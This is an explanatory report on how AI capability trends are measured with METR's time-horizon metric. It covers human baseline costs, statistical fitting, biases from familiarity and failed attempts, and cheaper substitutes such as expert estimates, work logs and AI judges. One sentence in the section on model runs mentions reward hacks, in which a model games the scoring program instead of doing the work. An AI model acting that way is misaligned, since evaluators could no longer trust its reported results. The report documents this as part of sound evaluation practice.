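# Measuring AI capability trends without timing people: AI judges of task difficulty, cheaper human data and usage records

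## Why task length is measured with people, and where that stops working

The time horizon measures AI capability in human working time. According to a fitted curve, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours without AI help. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its chart, to which METR later added new models, became perhaps the best-known picture of AI progress.

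Task length is measured by timing people as they do the tasks. This was affordable when the tasks that separated strong models from weak ones took minutes or a few hours. The strongest models now complete tasks that take people a working day or more, and timing people on work that long is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore turned to cheaper ways of collecting human times, language models that estimate how long a task would take a person, statistical inference from which models succeed at which tasks, logs of real AI use, and records of what firms and AI developers produce. Part of their interest comes from the possibility of a software-only singularity, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software while computing hardware stays fixed.

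Task length provides a common scale for measuring AI progress over many years, which ordinary benchmarks lack. An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of questions that is useful only for a short time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023. Scores then clustered around 90%, partly because some 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A harder benchmark replaces the old one, but nobody can say how much harder it is. With task length, the ratio between two models' results is meaningful. On METR's figures, GPT-2 managed tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5 managed tasks that take them about three hours.

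In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP), METR researcher David Rein gives another reason for timing people. Models can solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can do, yet they still struggle with slightly awkward computer tasks. Timing people who already have the relevant expertise keeps the rarity of that expertise from affecting the measure, which he suggests then comes closer to the number of actions a task requires. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that this may give similar lengths to tasks of very different difficulty, since multiplying two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation both take a couple of minutes for people who can do them. Rein agreed that this was a good question and said his answer was speculative. The question remains open, and it matters for every substitute that tries to reproduce human times.

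### From human attempts to a time horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contributed 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench contributed seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps of a few seconds, so that the suite could measure models from before 2023. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

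METR pays professionals, who average about five years of experience, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. Each timed attempt is called a human baseline, and a scoring program checks whether it succeeded. METR excludes failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task length. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

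A geometric mean multiplies the n values together and takes the nth root. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary (arithmetic) mean is two hours and twenty minutes. The geometric mean suits quantities that vary by factors, because one very slow person does not dominate it. In a note METR published nine months later, one of the paper's main authors estimates that arithmetic means would make the average task length about 25% longer.

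The model then attempts the same tasks inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task; *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results, gives the number as six. Each run counts as a success or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. Staff also look for reward hacks, runs in which the model games the scoring program instead of doing the work. Human reviewers decide how to score these runs, so a time horizon depends partly on human judgement about what counts as cheating.

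The last step fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the task length, and h and β are numbers fitted to each model's record. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula subtracts one logarithm from another, only the ratio of h to t matters. Going from one hour to two therefore lowers a model's odds of success by the same factor as going from four hours to eight.

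Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a model attempts five tasks six times each.

| Task length | Successes out of 6 | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 | 82% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 68% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 32% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 18% |

The best fit has h at two hours and β at about 0.77, using base-2 logarithms, so one unit is one doubling of task length. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% time horizon of about 35 minutes, which is about 3.5 times shorter than h.

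If the model succeeds three times instead of once on the eight-hour task, and all its other results stay the same, its 50% time horizon rises from two hours to about three and a quarter. Its 80% time horizon falls from 35 minutes to about 20, even though the model did no worse on any task. This happens because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the better result on the longest task flattens the whole curve. The METR note warns of this effect and advises against treating the 80% figure as an independent estimate. A similar effect may explain the first published result for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, a record at the time, and 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models.

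METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon, plotted against release date. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, the calendar time in which the best time horizon doubles. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. They computed the interval by bootstrapping, which involved randomly resampling the tasks, families of related tasks and runs 10,000 times and recalculating the doubling time for each resample. A sample with unusually hard tasks lowers the estimates for all models together, so the slope is more reliable than any single model's estimate.

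A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% time horizon refers to average success across tasks of that length, and task length is a much weaker predictor of success on any one task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each problem, so their times are closer to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor than to those of someone who knows the project.

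### Logarithms, ranks and correlation

Every step in this procedure works with ratios, and so do the substitutes. On a logarithmic scale, one minute, ten minutes and 100 minutes are evenly spaced because each is ten times the one before. Estimating two hours for a one-hour task and 20 hours for a ten-hour task are equal errors on this scale, since both estimates are too high by a factor of two, although the first is off by one hour and the second by ten. Because tasks range from seconds to days, the few longest would outweigh all the rest on a scale in plain hours.

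Researchers mostly use two statistics to judge whether cheap time estimates can replace measured times. A rank correlation compares only the order of the tasks. It is 1 if the estimates put them in exactly the right order and around 0 if the estimated order is unrelated to the true one. A log correlation, written r_log, is the ordinary correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and true times, so it also reflects whether the spacing is right. Suppose four tasks take 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and 16 hours, and someone estimates them at 60 minutes, 66 minutes, 72 minutes and 40 hours (these figures are also invented). The rank correlation is 1 because the order is perfect, but the log correlation is only about 0.8 because the first three estimates are nearly the same.

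An error that multiplies every time by the same factor doesn't affect either statistic. Estimates of 30 minutes, two hours, eight hours and 32 hours for the same four tasks are each twice the true length, but their log correlation with the true lengths is 1. A time horizon computed from them would also be twice too long. The doubling time would still be right, because a constant factor moves the whole trend line up without changing its slope. A factor that grows or shrinks with task length would change the slope and make the doubling time wrong.

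The logistic formula assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They fitted a curve to the models' successes and failures, requiring only that difficulty rise with human time. The curve was close to the straight line that the formula assumes over most of the range, but almost flat between two and 30 minutes. A model that moves from a three-minute to a 30-minute time horizon has therefore improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to five hours, though both jumps are tenfold. Their method also predicted results left out of the fitting better than METR's straight line did. They do not dispute the exponential trend, which relates time horizons to models' release dates. But in this case,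 accurate human times did not guarantee that equal jumps in time horizon meant equal improvements, and there is little data on the shape of the curve for tasks that take several days.

### Where the suite runs out

Fitting a success curve requires some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. METR enlarged its suite for this reason in January 2026. The new version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, including 31 that last eight hours or more, up from 14. Only 5 of those 31 have measured human times, compared with 6 of the 14 in the old version, so the increase came entirely from tasks with estimated lengths. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks rely on an expert's estimate of their length, whereas Kwa and colleagues had relied on researchers' estimates for 21 of 169 tasks (12%).

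For the longest tasks, then, estimates had largely replaced measured times before any of the more elaborate substitutes came into use. The METR note credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, with pointing out that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025 if the estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low. The author is far less worried about random errors, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

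Many of the suite's 228 tasks are also too easy to help measure a leading model. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical blog post from April 2026, broke down the results of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading public model that spring. The model succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks under four minutes and 94% of the time on those between 16 minutes and about an hour. None of those tasks helps locate the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks and is highly uncertain. According to Lee, METR's estimate for the model was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14 hours to 8 or 20.

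Choices in the analysis also start to matter once the suite has few tasks left that are too hard for the models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, which keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of early models by less. The choice of tasks has a larger effect. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, its estimate for a version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. An apparent change in the pace of progress may therefore partly reflect a change in the tasks.

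On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The model's result was about 16 hours, which is best read as a lower bound because it is at the edge of what the suite can measure. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October, treat Mythos as the end of the series.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected to the alarm that followed. He argued that 50% success is a low bar, and that the existing tasks leave plenty of room if 80% or 95% is required. He is right about 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from METR's data file as of October 2026, gives Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 60.6 hours) and an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes (interval 27 to 170 minutes). The 80% interval is proportionally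 tighter and lies where METR has many tasks. But the two horizons differ by a factor of ten, or a little over three doublings. At the 89-day doubling time METR measured for the period since 2024, switching to 80% would keep the existing tasks useful for only about ten more months. Raising the threshold to 99% wouldn't solve the problem either, because, according to the METR note, it would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in every length band, with well under 1% of them faulty.

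METR published its newest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two additions. The first is a group of tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, which extends the range by relying more on estimated lengths. The second is a set of open-ended tasks that call for judgement, where models did worse than at coding. METR's staff, for instance, found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. At least for those evaluations, experts judge the product without timing anyone.

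### What a human baseline costs

METR has not published a full account of what its baselines cost. Lee reports that it pays at least $50 an hour, which would put the 2,529 hours in the original paper at a minimum of about $126,000. In the AXRP interview Rein, speaking from memory, put the HCAST baselines alone at tens of thousands of dollars, possibly the low hundreds of thousands. Staff time is additional. According to a reply in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, "several researcher-years" went into an incomplete set of baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench. As of late 2025, Rein considered creating the tasks more expensive than timing people on them, though he expected timing to become the larger cost at some point.

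Lee calculates that each baseline for a 160-hour task, or four working weeks, would cost at least $8,000. METR has typically collected about four attempts per task, which would bring wages to $32,000 per task and $640,000 for 20 such tasks, even if every attempt succeeded. Some would fail, since 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the original paper succeeded. Failures also waste more money on longer tasks, and a failed attempt at a month-long task can waste a month's pay.

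Sums like these are small beside the budgets of AI developers, and the blog post raises the question of why METR did not simply buy more long tasks. One reason is that people to do them are hard to find. An experienced programmer can fit a three-hour task into an evening, but Lee points out that many would have to leave their jobs to do one that takes several weeks. Suitable long tasks are also scarce, because METR's method needs work that is self-contained, that a newcomer can start from written instructions, and that a program can score. Many one-hour jobs meet those conditions but few month-long ones do, since work on that scale usually involves colleagues and changing goals. According to the forecast in the reply about researcher-years, building and timing tasks will become exponentially harder while the results become less valid, until the time horizon in its original form is no longer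 worth maintaining.

Models also improve while human baselines are being collected. A month-long baseline takes at least a month to collect once the task has been built and checked, and in that time the length of task the best models can complete may grow by a third of a doubling. METR has already run into this problem with MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks it built with the research group Epoch AI. A METR researcher wrote in the same discussion that models seemed to have partly saturated MirrorCode while it was still in development.

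Measurements become unreliable at the time horizons where they matter most. Rein suggested, with little confidence, that AI speeding up AI research would become a serious concern at a time horizon of roughly 40 hours, a week of work. That is well above the 16 hours at which METR stops trusting its task suite.

### Two ways to replace the stopwatch

Instead of timing skilled people, researchers can estimate each task's length, using either people who spend less time on each task or a language model that reads the task description. They can then fit METR's curve as before and report the result in human hours, so new results can be added to the existing chart. The reliability of those results depends on how close the estimates are to the times skilled people would have needed, especially for tasks so long that nobody has checked.

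Another option is to measure capability without using task lengths. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together from scores alone. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it can combine many benchmarks, but its units have no meaning outside the index. Records of real work use units that do, such as hours saved or software shipped, though they describe people and AI working together. According to the reply quoted above, many of the new measures will probably not need task lengths. The reply also calls it plausible that METR will be able to tell whether next year's models let people achieve ten times as much, and whether those models are on course for a software-only singularity, without being able to tell whether their time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

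## Gathering human times more cheaply

Many human task times are already available. Developers log hours on their work, competition organisers record when teams solve each problem, and experienced people can often estimate how long a task should take. Collecting these figures costs far less than paying someone to do each task under observation. But people recorded them for other purposes, and none quite measures how long a skilled person new to the task would take, which is what METR's method requires.

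### What the existing records contain

Expert estimates are the cheapest option, because the expert only has to read the task. For the 21 estimated tasks in METR's original suite, Kwa and colleagues had a little more information, including the length of informal test runs and the measured lengths of similar tasks. But an estimate gives no indication of how wrong it is, and hardly anyone will ever check one for a task that takes weeks.

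GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work from dozens of occupations, uses times reported by professionals in those occupations. They know the work well, but there are no independent logs to check their figures against and no failed attempts to compare them with. Someone who knows the background to a job will also probably finish it sooner than a newcomer would.

Development teams list bugs and planned features in issue trackers, which sometimes include the hours a developer logged on each ticket. Anthropic has used such hours to test Claude's time estimates. The logged hours come from real work by people who usually know the code. But a ticket may not show whether the hours include discussion and review, how skilled the developer was, or whether an AI tool helped.

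Security competitions also provide human times, but only for the fastest team. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden string, and the organisers log when the first team solves each challenge. Researchers have used these first-solve times to test task lengths inferred from models' results. The logs don't show how many teams tried a challenge, how many people worked on it or how long the other teams needed. Suppose the logarithms of teams' times follow a bell curve, and a team one standard deviation faster than typical takes half the typical time. The fastest of ten teams would then finish in about a third of the typical time, and the fastest of 100 in less than a fifth, so challenges look shorter in more popular contests. First-solve times can also be too long, because the clock usually starts when the contest opens and a team may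 spend its first hours on something else.

Freelance prices measure time less directly. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark contains about 1,400 programming jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, worth more than $1 million in total. The price shows what a client would pay, but not how many hours the freelancer worked or at what rate. If price were a good stand-in for how long a job takes, models should fail more often on expensive jobs. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reported no significant correlation between a job's price range and the success of OpenAI's o1. This surprised METR, because the work resembles that in benchmarks where human time does predict success. METR advised against using price to measure a model's ability, and against using a video's length to judge how hard questions about it are.

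### SWE-bench Verified and a trend that was too fast

The time categories in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects such as Django and Matplotlib, show how rough estimates can affect a trend. Annotators working for OpenAI estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. They sorted the issues into four categories: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. Nobody did the tasks, and each category hides the differences between issues within it.

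Kwa and colleagues assigned each category the geometric mean of its limits, which gave lengths of 3.9 minutes, 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours. They then had their own contractors try six of the tasks. The two from the one-to-four-hour category took between two and three hours, close to the assigned two hours. The four from the shortest category took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 33 minutes, more than eight times the assigned 3.9 minutes and slightly more than the 30 minutes assigned to the next category.

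This pattern of error makes weak models look weaker than they are, because they mostly solve the easiest tasks. The effect is visible in the 50% time horizons.

| Model | METR's own tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer version) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
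| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the time horizon doubled about 2.6 times on METR's tasks and almost six times on SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. Kwa and colleagues consider the annotations a likely cause of the gap. They checked only four tasks in the category that matters most, too few to establish how much of the gap the annotations explain. But in their check, the estimates were nearly right for long tasks and badly wrong for short ones, and errors that vary with task length can change the slope of a trend.

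### Contractors and maintainers

Familiarity with the code probably explains much of that pattern. Kwa and colleagues tested its effect on five real issues from one of METR's internal code repositories, one of which contained two separate jobs. They recorded how long the repository's regular maintainers took, then gave some of the same work to outside contractors like those who do METR's baselines. A maintainer scored the results as if reviewing a colleague's code. A score of 1 meant the code could be merged as it was, and 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first.

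| Job | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and they spent some of that time learning what the project's tools were. Issue 11 required only simple comments across ten files.

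The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Issue 11 was one of the quickest jobs for a maintainer, yet no model completed it in 30 runs. That would be strange for a five-minute task, but it is about what one would expect from the models of the time on a 90-minute task. The models and the contractors struggled for different reasons, however. The models generally knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. The evidence is thin, with only three models and a handful of jobs, but it suggests that a time horizon describes the work of a capable outsider, and that an employee's logged hours will make the same job look much shorter.

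Familiarity probably changes the times of short tasks more than those of long ones, because much of the extra time a newcomer needs is spent only once per job. An hour spent getting to know the code turns a five-minute fix into a 65-minute one, 13 times as long, but turns an eight-hour job into only a nine-hour one. The errors in the SWE-bench Verified annotations followed this pattern. They were off by a factor of eight in the shortest category and about 1.1 in the one-to-four-hour category. METR also reviewed recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A collection that takes its short tasks from maintainers' tickets and its long ones from contractors would therefore contain a false trend even before any model was tested.

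### Failures and unfinished attempts

Kwa and colleagues leave failed attempts out of their estimates of task length, partly because estimating how the chance of success grows with time spent would require many more baselines per task. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or lack of the right expertise. But successful attempts tend to be quicker, so leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter. The effect is largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. The researchers conclude that they may be underestimating both the length of these tasks and the pace at which models are improving.

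When people give up or run out of time, the slowest people's times are the most likely to be missing. In an invented example, five people would finish a task in one, two, four, eight and 16 hours without a limit, which gives a geometric mean of four hours. If everyone stops after six hours, only the first three finish, and the geometric mean of their times is two hours. The same limit has no effect on a task that these people finish in six to 96 minutes, so it reduces the measured time only for longer tasks.

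Statisticians call a stopped attempt a censored observation, and they keep it in the data as "more than six hours". In the example, the middle value of the five is still correctly four hours, even though two of the times are unknown. Methods that fit a whole distribution can also use censored attempts. They work when stopping is unrelated to how much longer the person would have needed, as with a fixed time limit. A person who stops because the task is going badly would probably have needed longer than the average person still working at that point, so these methods would still underestimate the time.

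METR avoids the problem on RE-Bench by fixing the time and measuring the quality of the work. Each person gets eight hours to achieve the best possible score, so the task length is set at eight hours and no human attempt counts as a failure. A model succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. This method requires tasks with graded scores. People were also allowed to use AI tools on RE-Bench, so the score that models must match may be too high.

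For its July 2025 comparison, METR tried correcting human times using only the human success rate. It divided the time by the rate, so a one-hour task that half the people fail counts as two hours. The result is the average total time a person would need to succeed through repeated attempts, if every attempt took equally long. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks on which people succeeded 72% of the time, the correction raised every task's time by 38%.

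The correction matters far more when success rates vary between tasks. One of METR's benchmarks was a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions in three hours. The author, who had taken the contest four times, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. He estimated that a good contestant's success rate falls from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. If the last question is also the longest, the correction raises its time from about 24 minutes to about four hours, which is longer than the whole contest. The longest question then takes almost fifty times as long as the shortest, instead of five times, and most of that difference comes from the estimated success rates.

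### A human time horizon of an hour and a half

METR did not apply this correction to its own suite, arguing that many of the human failures have no counterpart in models. How reasonable that is depends on why people failed. Kwa and colleagues fitted the usual curve to their baseliners' successes and failures, as they would for a model, and got a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours. They had expected about eight hours, because they paid people for up to eight hours per task.

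They blame METR's bonuses, which rewarded baseliners for succeeding and for being faster than others. Someone who was unsure of a task could therefore earn more by guessing quickly, or giving up, and moving on to an easier one. Staff who reviewed the attempts saw people abandon tasks that seemed within their abilities. If this explanation is right, the 1.5 hours is a poor measure of how reliable a skilled person is when success matters.

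The blog post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for using the measured human results anyway. It notes that nobody has shown that people reach 50% or 80% success on very long tasks of this kind. Extending METR's human curve to month-long tasks gives a success rate of about 3%, so an AI system could match people on them with a success rate far below 50%. The post compares each model with the human curve to find the task length beyond which people are more reliable than the model. For GPT-5 this was about four and a half hours. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, because the model's success rate fell with task length almost as fast as people's did.

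The author warns against reading much into that number. In a check in the same post, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 drops to 36 minutes if better-paid people would have had a 50% chance of success on a 16-hour task, rather than the 22% that METR's human curve gives. The author argues that this would delay the projected date at which models overtake people only until late 2026, but that projection rests on a curve fitted to few models. An unmeasured difference of a little over a factor of two in people's success rate on the hardest tasks is enough to reverse the comparison, so the existing baselines don't show whether the model was more reliable than people.

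Weak incentives and real unreliability may both have contributed to the 22%. METR bases its case on watching attempts, and it has not published a comparison of otherwise similar people doing the same tasks for different pay. Some tasks also require guessing, so a determined person or a model can fail them as easily as an impatient contractor. Giving the long tasks to new people, and paying them enough to make persisting worthwhile, would show how far the 22% rises.

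The answer also affects the trend. On METR's human curve, people succeed about 74% of the time on 15-minute tasks. Dividing task times by success rates would make a 15-minute task about 1.4 times as long and a 16-hour task about 4.5 times as long. Progress from the first to the second would then take nearly eight doublings instead of six, making the doubling time over that stretch about a fifth shorter. If the failures were mostly due to the pay scheme, this correction would be too large.

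### Approximate times across nine benchmarks

METR's July 2025 comparison is the broadest test so far of what can be measured with approximate human times. Without running new experiments, METR fitted time horizons to nine existing benchmarks for which it could find public model scores and some basis for estimating human times. The human times came from whatever was available, such as the lengths of recorded demonstrations for OSWorld. For MATH, a set of contest problems, Thomas Kwa timed himself with a small app he built.

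Many benchmarks publish only an overall score for each model, which doesn't show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For these benchmarks, METR assumed that success falls at the average rate found in its own suite, then calculated the time horizon that would produce the published score. On its own suite, this shortcut gave results that were always within a factor of two of the full method's and usually within 25%. The shortcut was less accurate on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming benchmark where success falls much faster with task length than the shortcut assumes. It overestimated the time horizon of o4-mini, a strong model, and made the trend too steep.

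In software, mathematics and science questions, time horizons ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. On computer tasks that involve navigating screens and web pages, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured differently, doubled only about every 20 months.

Errors in the human times affect some of these findings more than others. The largest annotation error METR measured on SWE-bench Verified was about a factor of eight, in one category, so bad timing alone probably doesn't explain a 40- to 100-fold gap. The differences between doubling times of two and six months are less certain, because the SWE-bench Verified annotations may have been enough to halve a doubling time. METR says that the trends are fairly sensitive to the assumed task lengths and that each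 benchmark's result is noisy. The comparison is good evidence that growth was also rapid outside METR's tasks, but it only weakly indicates which of the fast-moving fields was moving fastest.

### MirrorCode: weeks of work that nobody timed

The longest tasks may have no human times at all. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), published on April 10, 2026, presents the first results of METR and Epoch AI's benchmark as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks. A model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can read the documentation and run the original program, and its version must produce exactly the same output on hundreds or thousands of tests. According to Epoch AI, about a third of the tests are hidden, so a model can't pass by storing the expected answers. Because the original program sets the standard, a computer can score weeks of work without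 human reviewers, which solves one of the main problems with long tasks.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the benchmark's main page, does not provide a task length, only estimates of how long people would take. It describes how Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. The model's version failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the same job would take an engineer without AI two to 17 weeks. For the most complex programs, the page estimates months, while *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI's June newsletter, estimates "weeks to months" for the hardest.

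Seventeen weeks is a little over three doublings of two weeks, or about nine months of progress at METR's 89-day doubling time. Even the lower figure, 80 working hours, is far beyond the 16 hours at which METR stops trusting its own suite. So if the range is right, AI can do some weeks-long tasks whichever end is closer to the truth, but the result can't be placed accurately on a trend line. Timing one engineer on gotree at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour would cost between $4,000 and $34,000, and would at least show which end is closer.

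The models may also have been familiar with the programs' source code, which the human estimate doesn't account for. The programs are open source, so their code was probably in the training data, and an engineer who had once read gotree's source would presumably need less time too. Epoch AI screened for signs of memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed none and failed on some that did. It concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results, although it cannot rule out some effect.

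### What a larger collection would need

Poor human data is common in AI research. In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked 115 human baselines against good practices from fields such as psychology and economics, and found most of the comparisons between people and AI untrustworthy. Many studies used too few people, and others in effect gave people and models different tasks. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) add that studies often recruit whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students or online workers, and leave out the uncertainty in their results. They regard human working time as a more meaningful scale than most, but note that METR's sample of people is very specific.

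Researchers collecting more human times would first have to decide whose time to measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI system. That sample makes sense for comparing AI with people in general, but it would not work for measuring task length, because most adults could not write custom code for a graphics processor in any reasonable time. Task length should be measured with people who do that kind of work, sampled more widely than through one organisation's contacts. The record of each attempt should include the person's experience in the field, whether they already knew the code or the subject, and what tools they used, so that researchers could estimate the effect of familiarity instead of guessing at it.

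The pay would have to make it worth continuing with a difficult task. An hourly wage with a bonus for success does this better than a bonus for speed, but gives slow workers less reason to hurry. When someone stops, the record should include the time spent and their reason for stopping, so that failed attempts remain usable.

Using work logs requires more care about consent than running a paid experiment does. METR's baseliners know that their screens and voices are recorded, but a developer who logged hours on a ticket two years ago did not agree to have them used to measure human speed. The employer may not want the code to leave the company. Workers also have a reason to adjust their logged times if they expect managers to see them.

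Several people should attempt each task, because individual times vary so much. If one person's time is typically off by a factor of two, the geometric mean of four people's times is typically off by a factor of about 1.4, and that of 16 people by about 1.2. Each attempt should come from a different person, since someone repeating a task is already familiar with it. More attempts will not remove an error that all of them share, such as a time limit that cuts off the slowest workers.

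Where human times still can't be measured, a task collection can at least label which task lengths are estimates and give their sources. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, already includes something similar. Under the standard, developers state how many people took part in the human baseline, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline explain why and describe how they obtained any expert judgements they used instead.

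## How an AI judge estimates the time a task takes a person

An AI judge is a language model that estimates how long a task would take a person. Experts supplied these estimates for many of METR's longest tasks, but an AI judge can process thousands of task descriptions in an afternoon. It will also give a number for any task, even one nobody has done, and the number alone doesn't show how far off it may be. Researchers therefore have to test judges on tasks with known human times. Few have done so, and their results depend heavily on what the judge could read and whose time it had to estimate.

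### What goes into the prompt

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompts used to ask two models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, how long tasks take people. Its own method infers a task's length from which models complete it, and the prompted estimates served as a comparison. For an issue from SWE-bench Verified, the judge sees the repository's name and the text of the issue, but not the code, the tests or the eventual fix. It has to imagine an experienced engineer who knows the repository moderately well, works without AI, writes proper tests and checks that nothing else has broken. The prompt lists reference times, ranging from 5–15 minutes for a typo to more than four hours for a change of architecture. The judge answers with a single estimate in minutes, a short justification, and separate times for investigating, writing and testing.

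Some details of this prompt could affect the judge's estimate. Its reference points change at 15 minutes, one hour and four hours, as do the benchmark's own time categories, so the researchers gave the judge the scale they would score it on. They also told it to estimate slightly higher when in doubt, on the grounds that engineers usually underestimate. The answer format puts the total before the breakdown, so the breakdown can only justify a total the judge has already given, unless the judge worked through the parts in its reasoning beforehand.

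Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses two simpler prompts, one for people's conversations with Claude and one for tickets from issue trackers.

| Test | What the judge reads | Whose time it estimates | Reference points | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, conversations | The whole transcript | A competent professional with all relevant context | None | A few sentences of reasoning, then hours |
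| Anthropic, tickets | Title and description | Not stated | None, or ten tickets with their true times | Hours, with no explanation |
| Liu and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Repository name and issue text | An engineer moderately familiar with the code | Four time ranges | Minutes, with a breakdown |
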